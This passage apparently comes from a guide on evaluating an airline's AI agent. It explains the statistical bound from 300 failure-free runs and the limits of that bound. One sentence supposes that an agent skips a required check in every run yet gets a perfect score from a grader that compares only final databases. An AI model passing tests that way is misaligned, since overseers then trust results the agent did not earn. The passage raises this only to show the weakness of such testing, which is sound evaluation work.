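### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose the agent handles 300 independent requests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/300, so the airline can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

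At 10,000 requests a month, a 1% failure rate would still mean 100 failures. A single failure among the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The calculation requires 300 separate requests. If the airline ran 30 requests ten times each, the agent might still fail every time on almost 10% of the kinds of request customers make. The requests must also resemble future ones, so a test using requests from a quiet week doesn't cover a storm or an attack.

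The bound applies only to failures the tester can detect. If the grader compares only the final databases, the agent could skip a required check in all 300 runs and still get a perfect score. The bound also weights all failures equally, so a clumsy reply counts as much as a refund to the wrong person.

The result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If developers fix each failure and rerun the same 300 requests until all of them pass, they have fitted the agent to the test, and the agent must pass 300 new requests before they can claim the 1% bound.
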